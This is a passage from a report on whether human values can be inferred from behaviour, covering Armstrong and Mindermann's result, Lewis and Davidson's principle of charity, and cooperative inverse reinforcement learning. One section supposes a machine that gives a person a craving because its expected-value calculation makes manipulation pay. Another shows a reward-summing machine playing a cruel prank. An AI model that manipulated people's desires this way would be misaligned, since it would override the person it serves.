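and the pair (−p, −R) fits the behaviour whenever (p, R) does. Applied to the friend's explanation, this gives a Clara who wants to be unhealthy, perversely aims at health instead, and is saved from it by temptation four days out of five. The two explanations differ by two minus signs, so their complexity is nearly the same. A machine that adopted the reversed one would work against everything Clara cares about.

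### What is proved and what is only argued

These proofs depend on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language *reasonable* if the conversions in the argument, such as running a planner or adding a minus sign, lengthen a program by no more than a small constant. Ordinary languages seem to qualify. A greedy planner, for instance, can be written with little more than a loop and a comparison. But someone could design a language in which the friend's explanation of Clara is the single character 0 and all the others are very long. For any two languages, the complexities they assign to the same thing differ by at most a fixed amount, but that amount can be arbitrarily large, and there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language. This is a gap in the formal result, but not a promising way around it, because whoever designed such a language would already have to know which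 explanation of Clara was right.

One referee of Armstrong and Mindermann's submitted draft pointed out that the number of pairs that count as "among the simplest" grows exponentially with the size of the constant. If the constant is 10 bits, about a thousand other pairs might count as simple alongside the degenerate ones, and if it is 100 bits, about 10^30 might. The referee asked for an upper limit on the constant, but the published paper doesn't give one.

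A few bits could be enough to settle the sign of the reward. Observers who favour simple explanations commonly halve an explanation's probability for each extra bit, so if the two minus signs add 10 bits, the reversed Clara would start out about a thousand times less likely than the original. But which version needs the minus signs depends on the language. Control engineers often describe a controller as minimising a cost. In a language built around minimising, the reversed pair could well be shorter, and the observer's confidence that Clara wants to be healthy would then depend on a programming convention.

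The largest gap in the argument is in the comparison between the degenerate pairs and the explanation that people would endorse. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the degenerate pairs are close to the minimum complexity. Occam's razor prefers those pairs only if the endorsed explanation is further from the minimum, which Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture. Their draft had derived it formally from an assumption that the same referee considered strong and unjustified, although the referee found their reply convincing and raised the paper's score.

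They give three arguments for the conjecture. One is that an explanation people would endorse has to contain a lot of detail about biases. In a well-known experiment, people's willingness to pay for goods shifted with the last digits of their social security numbers, an effect called anchoring. A full explanation must specify how strong this effect is for each person and product, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The degenerate pairs contain no such detail, because in each of them either all of a person's actions are mistakes or none are.

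Another argument is that human judgements of rationality vary. In a 1984 study, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found in 1974 that people disagreed about the rational answer to a puzzle about gambles, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument. An explanation that fits one person's judgement therefore contains information about both the judge and the person being judged. The last argument is that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to infer values from behaviour and have not found one.

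The argument from detail is weaker than it looks. A good explanation of a person is complex, but so is the person's policy. The shortest description of that policy might be a program that states the person's goals and habits of thought and computes their behaviour from them. In that case the endorsed explanation would be the simplest, and the degenerate pairs, each of which contains the policy, would be slightly longer. Christiano doubts that people are like this. He thinks human decisions come from a tangle of interacting processes and that there may be no good answer to what a perfect version of a person would do. The argument from disagreement seems stronger to me than the other two, or at least harder to avoid, because if two cultures endorse different explanations of the same behaviour, the simplest explanation can agree with at most one of them.

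Changing the measure of simplicity does not obviously help. An observer might also penalise running time, because the greedy pair is slow to run. Its planner has to recompute the policy for each action it compares. But Armstrong and Mindermann show that the indifferent pair avoids this penalty, and that the greedy pair does too if its planner can read the reward function's code and take a shortcut. Limiting only the reward function's complexity favours the indifferent pair, whose reward is zero, and limiting only the planner's complexity favours the greedy pairs. Requiring the planner and reward function to be about equally complex excludes all three pairs, but it would still allow a mixture that is indifferent in some states and greedy in others. Rohin Shah, introducing a repost of Armstrong's argument, cautions that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity. He takes it only as a hint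 that the methods machine-learning researchers use to favour simple models would fail as well.

A machine that is meant to improve on Clara's choices has to keep her reward function and replace her planner, so it needs the right division between them even when every division predicts the same behaviour. One might worry that this argument proves too much, because physicists explain events by laws and initial conditions, and a "law" that lists everything that happens would fit just as well. The ambiguity matters less in physics, since two theories that agree on every prediction serve a physicist equally well for most purposes.

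### Whether Kasparov was trying to lose

Stuart Russell has questioned how much the result matters in practice. In 1997 Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, won a game against the computer Deep Blue. His moves are consistent with trying to win, but also with trying to lose and failing. Armstrong reports in *Large language models can provide "normative assumptions" for learning human preferences* that Russell considers it ridiculous to suppose that Kasparov was trying to lose.

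Armstrong agrees, but thinks this certainty comes from knowing the context. He has played chess against his young daughter, tried to lose without making it obvious, and failed because she missed the move he had left for her. Kasparov would surely try to win a public match with a $700,000 prize, but he probably would not play his best against a young daughter of his own for 700,000 Monopoly dollars. To tell these cases apart, an observer has to know that people care about real money and not Monopoly money. Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of premise a *normative assumption*. It concerns what counts as rational or which aims are plausible, and an observer cannot learn it from behaviour.

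Russell's example shows that some normative assumptions can be weak. If Kasparov's moves are assumed to have affected the result, the only remaining question is whether he wanted to win or lose, and the assumption that people do better than chance at getting what they want is enough to answer it. A commenter on Armstrong's post suggested a similar condition. Another replied that it could fail in the cases that matter most. If people's actions are making the future worse by their own standards than random actions would, an observer who relied on the condition would conclude that they want the worse future.

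The condition also does not rule out the greedy pair. If Clara's reward function gives her 1 for whatever she does, she is doing far better than chance. The observer can therefore rule out that Clara hates everything she chooses, but not that she has never made a mistake. Wrongly assuming that people make no mistakes leads an observer to conclude that a struggling smoker prefers to smoke. Armstrong made a related point to a commenter who had picked up a kitchen knife that morning and made a sandwich instead of stabbing himself. That choice counts against a reversed reward function, but Armstrong replied that any particular reward function is easy to rule out and that a great many others remain, many of them simpler than the right one.

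Daniel Filan raised a different objection after a talk that Armstrong gave in 2020. In the formal set-up, a preference is anything that feeds into a decision, whereas in ordinary use someone who prefers a thing is more inclined to choose it. If that inclination is part of what "prefer" means, the description of the minimiser in the canteen misuses the word and is not a rival explanation. Armstrong agreed that a richer notion of preference is necessary and said that each such constraint removes many possibilities, though not nearly enough. The observer accepts the link between preferring and choosing before looking at any behaviour, whether that link is an assumption about people or part of the word's meaning.

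### Evidence from brains and from evolution

The theorem applies to observers who know only behaviour. Two people with the same policy could have different brains, and examining their brains might show which explanation of each person's behaviour is right.

Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker player, Alice, who has a strong hand and must call or fold. Her opponent, Bob, has been betting with great confidence. Alice may want his money, or she may want to put him in a good mood by letting him win. If she calls, she may want the money and believe that her hand is better, or she may want to lose and believe that his is. Armstrong points out in *Poker example* that her action rules out some combinations of beliefs and wants, but doesn't rule out any belief or want on its own.

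Suppose Alice runs on a computer program that the observer can read. One program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. Another estimates it from Bob's manner and calls if it is below one half. The first looks like the program of someone who wants money, and the second like the program of someone who wants Bob. But this reading relies on the names of the variables, and nothing in a brain is labelled. In practice, a friend would judge what Alice wants by watching what she does when she knows Bob's hand. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, but say that we already make a huge number of normative assumptions when we interpret people this way.

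Sometimes even an agent's complete program doesn't settle what the agent wants. *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* (Armstrong, 2017) describes an agent that presses one button until an outsider flips a switch, then presses another button until the outsider flips it back. The agent might want to press the first button, with the switch acting like coercive brain surgery, or it might want to press the second, with the switch freeing it from a tiresome social obligation. The switch might also change which button it enjoys. The agent is so simple that there may be no correct answer. A human brain has far more structure, so knowledge of the brain could narrow the possibilities a great deal, but only after someone has decided what kind of structure counts as a preference.

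The case matters because machines can flip such switches in people. If a manipulative advert makes people buy a product, a machine may conclude that they like it. Armstrong and Mindermann show that even a small probability that they do can make manipulation look worthwhile. Suppose Clara gets 0.5 units of reward a day if the machine leaves her alone. The machine could instead give her a craving that is trivial to satisfy. Satisfying it would give her 1 unit a day if the craving is now what she wants, and 0.499 by her original reward function. If the machine assigns only a 1 per cent probability to the craving being what she wants, manipulation has an expected value of 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.499 = 0.504, slightly more than the 0.5 from leaving her alone.

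Evolution is another possible source of evidence. A reader of Armstrong's post on language models proposed that, because humans evolved by natural selection, their rewards should correlate with reproductive success and their decision-making should be efficient for the environment it evolved in. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss a similar idea, that many biases are sensible uses of limited brainpower in ancestral conditions. This could tell an observer something about the planner. But selection favours behaviour that leaves more descendants, and a person and their sign-flipped counterpart behave identically, so selection can't favour either one except through the negligible extra computation needed for two minus signs.

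To infer people's goals from evolution, the observer must also assume that people want roughly what selection favoured. Armstrong and Mindermann say this assumption is certainly false. Someone who uses contraception, for example, is not usually mistaken about their own goals. Christiano expects that any principled answer to what the brain is optimising would be something like reproductive success, which is "not the answer we are looking for".

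### What behaviour can reveal once something is assumed

Assuming that an agent is perfectly rational does not make its behaviour fully predictable either. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) considers an observer who knows what an AI system is trying to achieve and assumes that it chooses optimally given its beliefs. The observer also assumes that the system correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the setting where it is observed, but does not know the rest of the system's model of what causes what in the world.

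Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical system that chooses between two treatments for a disease that also depends on blood pressure. The system then has to treat patients who take a second drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that make the same predictions about everything the system has seen but imply that different treatments are better for the new patients. An observer cannot tell which model the system has, and so cannot predict its choice.

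The system's past behaviour and the results still narrow the possibilities. Treatment outcomes lie between 0 and 1, so without any data the system's estimate of one treatment's advantage over the other could be anywhere from −1 to 1. With the data, it must lie between −0.4 and 0.8. If the whole range were above zero, the observer could rule out the system choosing the other treatment. This is more likely when the new conditions were already common in the old setting. But if the system learns only that something has changed, not how, the observer can't rule out any decision.

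Bellot and colleagues also consider an observer who does not know the system's goal. With no assumption about how that goal relates to the measured outcome, behaviour again gives no information about what the system will do next. If the system is assumed to count at least 90 per cent of measured recoveries as successes, whatever the treatment and blood pressure, the advantage lies between −0.64 and 0.82, a wider but still informative range. The result agrees with Armstrong and Mindermann's main point that behaviour has to be combined with some premise about goals.

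That premise can be something other than rationality. An observer who knew that Clara always takes what she likes least could infer her tastes from her lunches as easily as one who knew that she takes what she likes best. An observer could also assume something about her reward function, such as that she would rather be healthy than ill, and treat the doughnuts as evidence about her planner. Shah and colleagues have tried to learn a person's planner from tasks where the reward is already known. In Everitt and colleagues' setting, all the positive results depend on the assumption that the reward signal is reliable in some states and wrong in only a limited number of the others.

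Weaker versions of rationality can be enough for some purposes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies someone who is still finding out what they like, such as a new user of a film service. It assumes only that the person's average regret per choice shrinks towards zero over time. The observer's best guess is then that the person likes their most recent choice best. If the person loses at most 100 units of reward over 10,000 choices while learning, an observer who follows this rule loses at most 101. But the observer can't learn how much better the favourite is, because every method of estimating the sizes of the rewards keeps failing on some learner. If the observer assumes instead that the person's choices approach those of a Boltzmann-rational person with a known β, the observer can also infer the sizes, up to an added constant,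 from how often the person chooses each option.

So the observer must make some assumption, but can choose which one. Armstrong and Mindermann add that the theorem also applies to human observers. People constantly judge what others want and where they have gone wrong, and their judgements often agree, so they must share assumptions that they did not get from watching behaviour. Decades earlier, the philosophers Donald Davidson and David Lewis had tried to state those assumptions.

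## The principle of charity and what it adds to rationality

Davidson and Lewis worked on *radical interpretation*, the problem of finding out what someone believes, wants and means when we start with no knowledge of their mind. In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) imagined a man named Karl about whom we know every physical fact, including how he moves, what light and sound reach him, what the particles in his body are doing, and how he would move if things were different. From these facts we have to work out his beliefs, his desires and the meanings of his sentences.

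Lewis wanted to know what makes it true that Karl wants one thing and not another. He used the all-knowing interpreter to dramatise that question, and did not intend the interpreter's task as a practical one.

Inferring a person's beliefs and desires from behaviour is like inferring a reward function from a policy. Behaviour depends on both beliefs and desires, just as a policy depends on both a planner and a reward function, so changing a guess about one can be offset by changing the guess about the other. Speech adds another unknown, which is what the person's words mean. If Karl shouts "Ionlay!" when a lion appears, the word may mean "lion" and he has identified the animal correctly, or it may mean "tiger" and he has mistaken the lion for a tiger.

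Lewis's interpreter has more information than the observer in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, who knows only behaviour, but still has to know what makes a brain state a desire. Lewis took his answer from common sense. People know roughly how perception, belief, desire and action normally fit together, and for Lewis a state counts as a desire only if it more or less fits this pattern. He also claimed that nearly all human beings have states that fit it, an empirical claim he thought so well confirmed that we take it for granted.

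### From agreement to understanding

The term "principle of charity" comes from the philosopher Neil Wilson, who proposed in 1959 that we take a name to refer to whatever makes as many of the speaker's statements true as possible. If Charles says that Caesar conquered Gaul, crossed the Rubicon and married Boadicea, he is talking about Julius Caesar and is wrong about the marriage. W. V. Quine turned the idea into advice for translators in 1960. If a translation makes people say things that are obviously false, the translator has probably misunderstood their words.

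Davidson's principle of charity is stronger than an assumption of rationality alone. According to Ludwig's *Rationality, Language, and the Principle of Charity*, Davidson held that we can interpret someone's speech only by assuming that they are largely rational and that most of their beliefs are true. He later treated these as separate principles. *Coherence* requires the interpreter to find a largely rational pattern in the person's attitudes. *Correspondence* requires the interpreter to assume that the person is responding to the same features of the world the interpreter would respond to in their place.

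Richard Grandy argued in 1973 that maximising agreement can give the wrong result. In his example, Paul arrives at a party and says that the man with the martini is a philosopher. The man in front of him is not a philosopher and is drinking water from a martini glass. The only guest with a real martini is out in the garden, where Paul can't see him, and happens to be a philosopher. An interpreter who maximises agreement would have to take Paul to mean the man in the garden. Grandy proposed a *principle of humanity* instead, under which the interpreter attributes beliefs and desires that relate to each other and to the world in much the way our own do. Under this principle, Paul means the man in front of him and is wrong, as anyone in his position would be.

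The difference matters for Ana's colleague Ben, who may eat noodles every evening because he wrongly believes that the café is always full. An interpreter who maximises agreement would avoid attributing this false belief to him and would conclude that he prefers noodles. Under the principle of humanity, whether to attribute the belief depends on what Ben has seen. The belief makes sense if he tried the café three times and found it full each time, which would happen to about one person in 125, but not if he walks past its empty tables every evening.

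Lewis's principle of charity is close to Grandy's. In a crude version, we would give Karl our own beliefs and desires wherever the other constraints allow it. Lewis preferred a version that allows for Karl's history. It requires that some common way of learning from evidence would lead us to roughly our beliefs, given our evidence, and Karl to roughly his, given his own. It also requires that some common set of basic values would produce roughly our desires, given our beliefs, and roughly Karl's, given his. The match is only approximate because upbringing also affects basic values, such as whether Karl likes raw eel.

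The principle of charity makes the interpreter's own outlook the standard, as Lewis admitted. "Better we should go by an opinion we don't hold?" he asked. This is a fair reply, but it does not ensure that interpreters agree. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson point out in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory* that three people with different desires, beliefs and evidence would each interpret the same woman charitably and reach three different results.

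### Two rules and one doughnut

Lewis separated charity from a rule he called the *Rationalization Principle*, under which Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. If his arm goes up, we should find beliefs and desires that make raising it a good idea. Lewis hoped to state this in terms of decision theory, so that Karl's action has the highest expected utility of all the actions open to him, given his beliefs and desires. (*Utility* is a number for how much he wants an outcome, much like total reward.) Four more principles in the 1974 paper deal mainly with language.

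In this report's terms, Rationalization is an assumption about the planner, and Charity is an assumption about which rewards and beliefs are plausible to begin with. An observer who reasons by Bayes' rule uses both. Writing B for the person's beliefs,

P(B, R | π) ∝ P(π | B, R) × P(B, R).

Rationalization governs P(π | B, R), the probability of behaviour π if the person has beliefs B and reward function R. Charity governs P(B, R), the probability of that combination of beliefs and reward function before the observer has seen any behaviour.

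Clara, who takes the doughnut and leaves the salad, shows what each rule does. The table applies both of them strictly.

| Explanation of Clara's choice | Rationalization | Charity |
|---|---|---|
| She likes doughnuts and takes what she likes | Allows | Allows |
| She hates doughnuts and takes what she likes least | Excludes | Allows |
| She would prefer the salad but takes the doughnut from habit | Excludes | Allows |
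| She wants to be ill and knows that doughnuts are unhealthy | Allows | Excludes |
| She wants to be healthy and believes, against all her evidence, that the doughnut is healthier | Allows | Excludes |
| All she wants is to do exactly what she does | Allows | Excludes |
| She wants above all to be healthy, knows the salad is better, and gives in to temptation | Excludes | Allows |

Charity is needed in addition to behavioural evidence because Clara would take the same lunches whether she liked doughnuts or wanted to be ill. Rationalization is still needed because hating doughnuts is an intelligible taste, so Charity alone would not rule it out.

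Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning usually state their version of Rationalization and leave Charity implicit. They usually assume the person's beliefs are true, which is the crude version of Charity applied to beliefs. When they describe a driver's reward with a fixed list of features, they rule out any aim the features don't measure. Each of these choices excludes some explanations before the researchers observe any behavior.

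The last row of the table is a problem for the strict rules, because it may well be the explanation Clara and her friends would give. Elliott (2023), in *Radical Misinterpretation*, argues that Lewis never wanted the strict version, although he is commonly read as saying that the correct interpretation makes a person as rational as possible. Lewis wrote in 1994 that human rationality is very imperfect and that ordinary people know it, so the standard is what Elliott calls near-enough rationality. If it is common sense that people give in to doughnuts, an interpretation on which Clara never does fits common sense less well, even though it makes her more rational.

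That makes the temptation explanation possible again, but doesn't settle when to prefer it. Lewis sketched the standards of near-enough rationality without working them out, and an observer who wants to infer Clara's reward function still needs to know which temptations people give in to, and how often.

Lewis (1983), in *Philosophical Papers*, offered another way to find a mistake, by interpreting a kind of creature before interpreting any one member of it. His example is a mass-produced calculator, the Texas Instruments 58C. In a normal 58C, a certain hardware state stores the number 6099241494 in register 17. A defective one can be in the same state without its usual effects, and we would still say that the number is in the register. In the same way, Karl might want fame because he is in the state that is a desire for fame in most people, even if the best interpretation of Karl alone would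 not give him that desire. A smoker who has never gone a day without a cigarette could then still want to quit. But to establish this, the observer would have to compare different people's inner states, which their choices alone don't reveal.

Lewis expected that in some cases no interpretation would satisfy all the rules and several compromises might do equally well. He suggested that the confused desires of a compulsive thief might be such a case. But he refused to accept that two very different interpretations could both satisfy the rules perfectly. He wrote that anyone who proved they could would only have proved that some rule was still missing. This is a weakness in his position, because it means that no proof could count against it. In Lewis's terms, Armstrong and Mindermann's result can be read as showing that simplicity is not the missing rule.

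### Whether a mind has to be mostly rational

Davidson thought that we have to be charitable when we interpret a creature's behaviour, because if we could not find a largely rational pattern in it, we would have no grounds for saying that the creature had beliefs or desires. Ludwig sets out the case for this view. To believe that there is a gun in the desk drawer, someone has to believe many other things, such as that guns fire bullets, that drawers open and that a desk is bigger than its drawer. If we took these beliefs away one at a time, we would become less and less sure that the person was thinking about a gun. Similarly, we understand why a driver stepped on the brake only by supposing that the driver wanted to stop and thought that the brake would stop the car.

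On this view, irrationality is what Davidson called a "perturbation of reason", a local failure that we can recognise only because so much around it makes sense. The view also supports Daniel Filan's objection that the description of the minimiser misuses the word "prefer".

Some psychologists say that experiments show the opposite. In one, subjects see four cards marked E, C, 5 and 4, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They have to turn over as few cards as possible to check the rule that a card with a vowel has an odd number on its other side. The right answer is E and 4, because only a vowel paired with an even number breaks the rule, but many people choose E and 5.

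Ludwig replies that the experimenters could only call this a mistake because they had already assumed that the subjects understood the instructions, wanted to answer correctly and knew what a vowel was. He adds that the subjects may have understood the rule differently. If a card sharp says that a card with a certain mark is an ace, we assume that all the aces have the mark, since otherwise the remark would be little use. Someone who understands the vowel rule this way has a reason to turn over the 5.

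The argument that the experiments presuppose a lot of rationality is convincing. Reinterpreting the subjects' answers is riskier, because an interpreter who is free to revise the beliefs attributed to people about a task can explain away almost any error. Ludwig limits this risk by pointing out that people see their mistake when someone explains it to them, which is evidence beyond the choice itself.

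Stephen Stich and Christopher Cherniak questioned how rational a thinker must be. We can imagine people who find our easiest inferences hard and our hardest ones easy, so perhaps there is no core of reasoning that everyone must share. Ludwig doubts that this example makes sense, because someone who could not make the simplest inferences involving a concept would not have that concept. The imagined people would therefore not be having the same thoughts as us.

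In *Radical interpretation and epistemology*, McGinn rejects the need for charity. McGinn argues that Davidson is wrong to think interpretation is charitable by its nature, because sceptical questions about whether there is an external world, or whether other people have minds, would then not arise, and they plainly do. McGinn prefers to start with what the person perceives and only then assign beliefs and meanings. For Ben, this would mean finding out what he has seen through the café window before deciding what he believes about its tables.

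McGinn's argument is strongest against the assumption that people's beliefs are mostly true. It is weaker against the assumption that people act sensibly on their beliefs, because someone whose whole world was an illusion could still do that.

Even if Davidson were entirely right, the observer would learn only that the person's planner is mostly good. A mostly good planner could still be wrong about cigarettes, or about something else instead, and the observer has to know which to infer the person's reward.

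### Whether any behaviour could break the rules

Adrian Piper, in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, objects that Lewis's two rules are either false or empty. They seem false of real people. If we all shared basic values, we would not have to avoid politics, religion and sex to keep up the appearance of understanding one another. Neurosis, weakness of will and impulsive behaviour are all evidence against the idea that people choose what best serves their desires. Lewis's defenders can add qualifications about limited knowledge and poor judgement, but Piper thinks that most people still would not fit the rules, and that with enough qualifications the rules would have almost no content.

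Piper argues that if the rules are instead definitions, everything Karl does will trivially confirm them, because the interpreter can always invent some final desire that his behaviour serves efficiently. Karl might not even know of this desire. By assuming that Karl is basically like us, the interpreter also loses the chance to discover where his motives differ.

The charge of emptiness is correct about Rationalization on its own. Armstrong and Mindermann's greedy pair, which gives a person a reward for whatever they do, is the kind of invented desire that Piper describes. The charge is weaker against the two rules together, because Charity restricts which desires the interpreter may invent. If Karl ate a saucer of mud every morning and nothing in his life explained it, no interpretation could satisfy both rules. So the rules can fail, as long as the interpreter does not loosen one whenever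 the other is hard to satisfy.

The worry that Charity hides real differences is harder to answer. An interpreter with a strong prior in favour of familiar desires needs a lot of evidence to recognise an unfamiliar one, and where several desires predict the same behaviour, no amount of evidence is enough. If Karl really did have a basic desire for mud, Charity would lead us to look for another explanation, such as a vitamin deficiency or a religious duty.

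### Whether choices can reveal beliefs as well as desires

Decision theory seemed to offer a more rigorous solution. Its *representation theorems* show that if a person's preferences satisfy certain conditions, an interpreter can calculate probabilities and utilities that would produce those preferences. The probabilities stand for beliefs and the utilities for desires. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson consider this the best argument that radical interpretation is possible, but argue that it fails.

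Lewis and Davidson both referred to Richard Jeffrey's 1965 decision theory, for which Ethan Bolker proved a representation theorem. The theorem's conditions are fairly mild, but they don't settle what a person believes. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson give the example of Karla, who considers two pieces of news. One is that it will snow in London in December and she will have a successful career, and the other is the same but with snow in Copenhagen. Presumably there is a fact about which of the two she thinks is more likely. The table gives two interpretations of Karla, with made-up numbers. Learning nothing new has a utility of zero.

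| Interpretation | London: probability | London: utility | Copenhagen: probability | Copenhagen: utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 2 | 0.24 | 1 |
| B | 0.40 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.67 |

Karla thinks the Copenhagen news is more likely in A and the London news is more likely in B, but probability times utility is the same in A and B for each piece of news (0.4 for London and 0.24 for Copenhagen). The interpreter gets from A to B by multiplying each probability by 1 + u/2, where u is the utility in A, and dividing the utility by the same number. If the interpreter does this for everything Karla has an opinion about, and nothing in A is worse than −2, all her preferences stay the same. The order of the probabilities changes here because she likes the London news better, so the interpreter can replace a stronger desire in A with a stronger belief in B.

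Other theorems do give a single answer, but Hattiangadi and Stefánsson find that each requires too much of Karla or of the interpreter. Leonard Savage's theory requires preferences about acts that have the same result whatever happens. Even a relaxed version requires an act with the same result whether a meteorite kills everyone or humanity survives for another 200,000 years, and it is hard to see how anyone could perform such an act or think they could. Richard Bradley's version uses preferences between conditional statements, such as "if it's chicken, there will be white wine" and "if it's beef, there will be beer". Offering someone a choice between chicken with wine and beef with beer does not reveal which conditional they prefer. James Joyce adds facts about which of two claims a person finds more likely, but those are among the things the interpreter is trying to find out.

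Elliott replies that this is a good argument against a theory Lewis did not hold. Lewis never claimed that preferences alone determine beliefs. In his later work, an interpretation with probabilities P and utilities U has to make sense of what the person would do after receiving any evidence e and updating P to P(·|e). For example, if Karl is afraid of clowns, he is disposed to run from red noses and silly shoes, and this disposition is part of his fear even if he never meets a clown.

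We can test whether Ben ate noodles because of a false belief by showing him through the window that the café has free tables. If he then goes in, a false belief probably explains his earlier choice. If he still walks to the noodle bar, it probably doesn't. An interpreter who knew which weather forecasts Karla had read would likewise have some evidence about where she expects snow.

Elliott also argues that we can't infer preferences directly from choices. In one example, Karl is cycling towards another cyclist who is in the wrong lane. He prefers changing lanes to continuing, and continuing to stopping. To test the second preference, we might take away the option of changing lanes. But if Karl learns that he can't change lanes, he may suppose that the other cyclist can't either, and stop. The test has changed his beliefs, so his choice no longer shows what he preferred before.

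Hattiangadi and Stefánsson anticipated an appeal to evidence. They say the interpreter could use Karla's evidence only after finding out how she understood it and what she believed before, which is what the interpreter is trying to learn. Elliott replies that this objection assumes a fixed order of steps. Lewis's interpreter works out experiences, beliefs and desires together, and each limits the possibilities for the others.

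This is a good defence of Lewis's theory, but it doesn't show that only one interpretation would remain. Lewis expected that many interpretations would fit a person's evidence and behaviour, and he relied on further limits on what people can intelligibly believe and want. For example, he held that a basic craving for a saucer of mud makes no sense. According to Elliott, Lewis said very little more about these limits, so the part of the theory needed to choose between the remaining interpretations is the least developed.

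Inverse reinforcement learning mostly avoids the problem of separating beliefs from desires by assuming that the person's beliefs are true. Fixing the probabilities at 0.20 and 0.24 rules out every interpretation in the table except A. If Karla's real beliefs are those in B, the observer gets her utilities wrong and cannot detect the mistake from her preferences.

### Inferring one value from another

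Assumptions about what people want can also fill gaps in the evidence from their behavior. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) considers things people care about but never get a chance to act on. He is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin does not want a scorpion in the bedroom tonight, although he has never met the cousin or seen them near a scorpion. He infers this from other things the cousin presumably wants, such as staying healthy and uninjured, which a scorpion would threaten.

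De Font-Reaulx argues that human values only look like an unpredictable jumble. We want many things because we expect them to lead to other things we want, so an observer can reason from one value to another in the same way as from an action to a value. He writes the value of an outcome o as

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x),

where r(o) is how much the person values o for itself, and the sum runs over the outcomes x that o affects. Impact(o, x) is the expected value of what happens regarding x if o occurs, minus the expected value if it does not, using the person's own beliefs.

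His example is Miriam, who gets vaccinated against the flu. Suppose she values having the flu at −10 and not having it at 0, and believes the vaccine cuts her risk from 20 per cent to 5 per cent. If she doesn't care about vaccination for its own sake, its value to her is −10 × 0.05 − (−10 × 0.20) = 1.5. If she came to believe that the vaccine didn't work, the value would drop to zero. An observer who thought she simply liked vaccinations would not predict this drop, or that she might avoid a coughing colleague.

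De Font-Reaulx thinks that inverse reinforcement learning encourages this error because it treats everything a person values as rewarding in itself. This criticism is only partly fair, because the standard model distinguishes the reward of a step from the value of where it leads, and an observer who includes the flu in the model can attach the reward to staying well. In a single environment, however, potential shaping makes a reward for being vaccinated and a reward for avoiding the flu fit the same behaviour. An observer who knew what Miriam believes vaccines do, and who assumed that people dislike illness rather than that they enjoy injections, would have reason to favour the reward for avoiding the flu.

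This assumption is a form of Lewis's charity about basic values. It does not follow from the rational structure of someone's values, because a person who wanted to be stung would have values that were just as well organised and would be pleased to find the scorpion. Reasoning in the other direction, from Miriam's vaccination to her dislike of the flu, also requires charity, since her employer might require the vaccine. The structure does let us infer many of a person's other values from a few assumptions about basic ends. De Font-Reaulx hopes that a machine could use it to predict how people would feel about catastrophes that have never happened, where statistics from past choices are least reliable. Statistical methods can predict which unfamiliar bands a Spotify user will like, but only because many other listeners have already heard them.

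The method works best when the person's beliefs about causes are true. De Font-Reaulx describes someone who values smoking only because they falsely believe it hardly affects their health. An observer can infer from the same basic values both that this person wants to smoke and that they would not want to if they knew the risks. He leaves open which of these a machine should act on.

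## Assuming that people mean well

Lewis's principle of charity leads an observer to expect aims that make sense, but such aims can still be bad. Envy and greed are easy to understand. Whether the observer must also assume that people mean well depends on which of three claims that phrase covers:

- The person's aims are morally good.
- The person wants the observer to succeed in learning those aims.
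- The person acts sincerely, as they would if nobody were watching.

In ordinary cases, some of these claims can be true while others are false. A skilled thief works at night and believes no one can see him. Nora praises her neighbour Marcus's roses to his face but hopes they die. A cook teaches a trainee to fillet a fish, cutting slowly and tilting the knife to show the angle.

| Person | Has good aims | Wants the observer to succeed | Acts as if unobserved |
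|---|---|---|---|
| Thief | No | No | Yes |
| Envious neighbour | No | Only if the observer works for her | No |
| Teacher | Yes | Yes | No |

The thief fits standard inverse reinforcement learning best of the three. The method's behavioural models describe someone who pursues a reward function and ignores any observer, so they rely on only the third claim.

If a thief picks the house with the weaker lock nine times out of ten, and a cook picks the sharper of two knives just as often, the Boltzmann model gives the same estimate of βΔ for both, regardless of whether their aims are admirable.

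Observers can still bring in moral assumptions by accident. If their features include locks and street lights but not other people's jewellery, they may conclude that a thief values weak locks for their own sake.

Insincerity is a more serious problem. If the thief notices a camera in a shop, he may browse like any other customer. An observer who takes Nora's compliments at face value will think she wants the roses to thrive. The cook has the best intentions of the three, but an observer who mistakes his lesson for ordinary cooking will conclude that he likes to cut slowly.

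### Learning a bad aim without serving it

An observer can work out what a thief wants without wanting it too. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a robot that learns from watching someone's morning routine that she wants coffee. The robot should not come to want coffee itself. They therefore give it the fixed objective of maximising her reward, so learning what she wants helps it pursue that objective.

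*Human Compatible* (Russell, 2019) makes the same point with a robot in a vegetarian household. The robot learns to predict what vegetarians like to eat and doesn't cook meat for them, but it will cook meat for the neighbours if they borrow the robot for a weekend.

A machine can infer a person's aims without helping to achieve them. Police, for example, might use a computer to infer a thief's aims and predict which house he will try next. But Russell proposes that a machine's only objective should be to realise human preferences, which include those of thieves and sadists.

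Counting everyone's preferences gives victims some protection. Suppose a cruel prank would reduce its victim's reward by 10 units and increase one onlooker's by 3. A machine that adds up rewards would not play it. With four such onlookers, though, the total gain would be 12, and the machine would go ahead. Goodin (2010), in *Laundering preferences*, calls such cases a continual embarrassment for moral theories that count only what people want. These theories give no way to distinguish the benefit of feeding a starving person from the benefit of indulging his sadism.

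### Whether cruel and envious wishes should count

The economist John Harsanyi held that a person's own preferences are the final test of what is good for that person, but he would not count all of them. In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour*, Harsanyi (1977) first replaces people's *manifest* preferences, which their behaviour shows, with their *true* preferences, which they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest care and were in the right state of mind. He then excludes preferences that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice, even if they are true preferences. He argues that our duties to others rest on goodwill, and that no amount of goodwill towards one person could oblige us to help that person hurt another out of malice.

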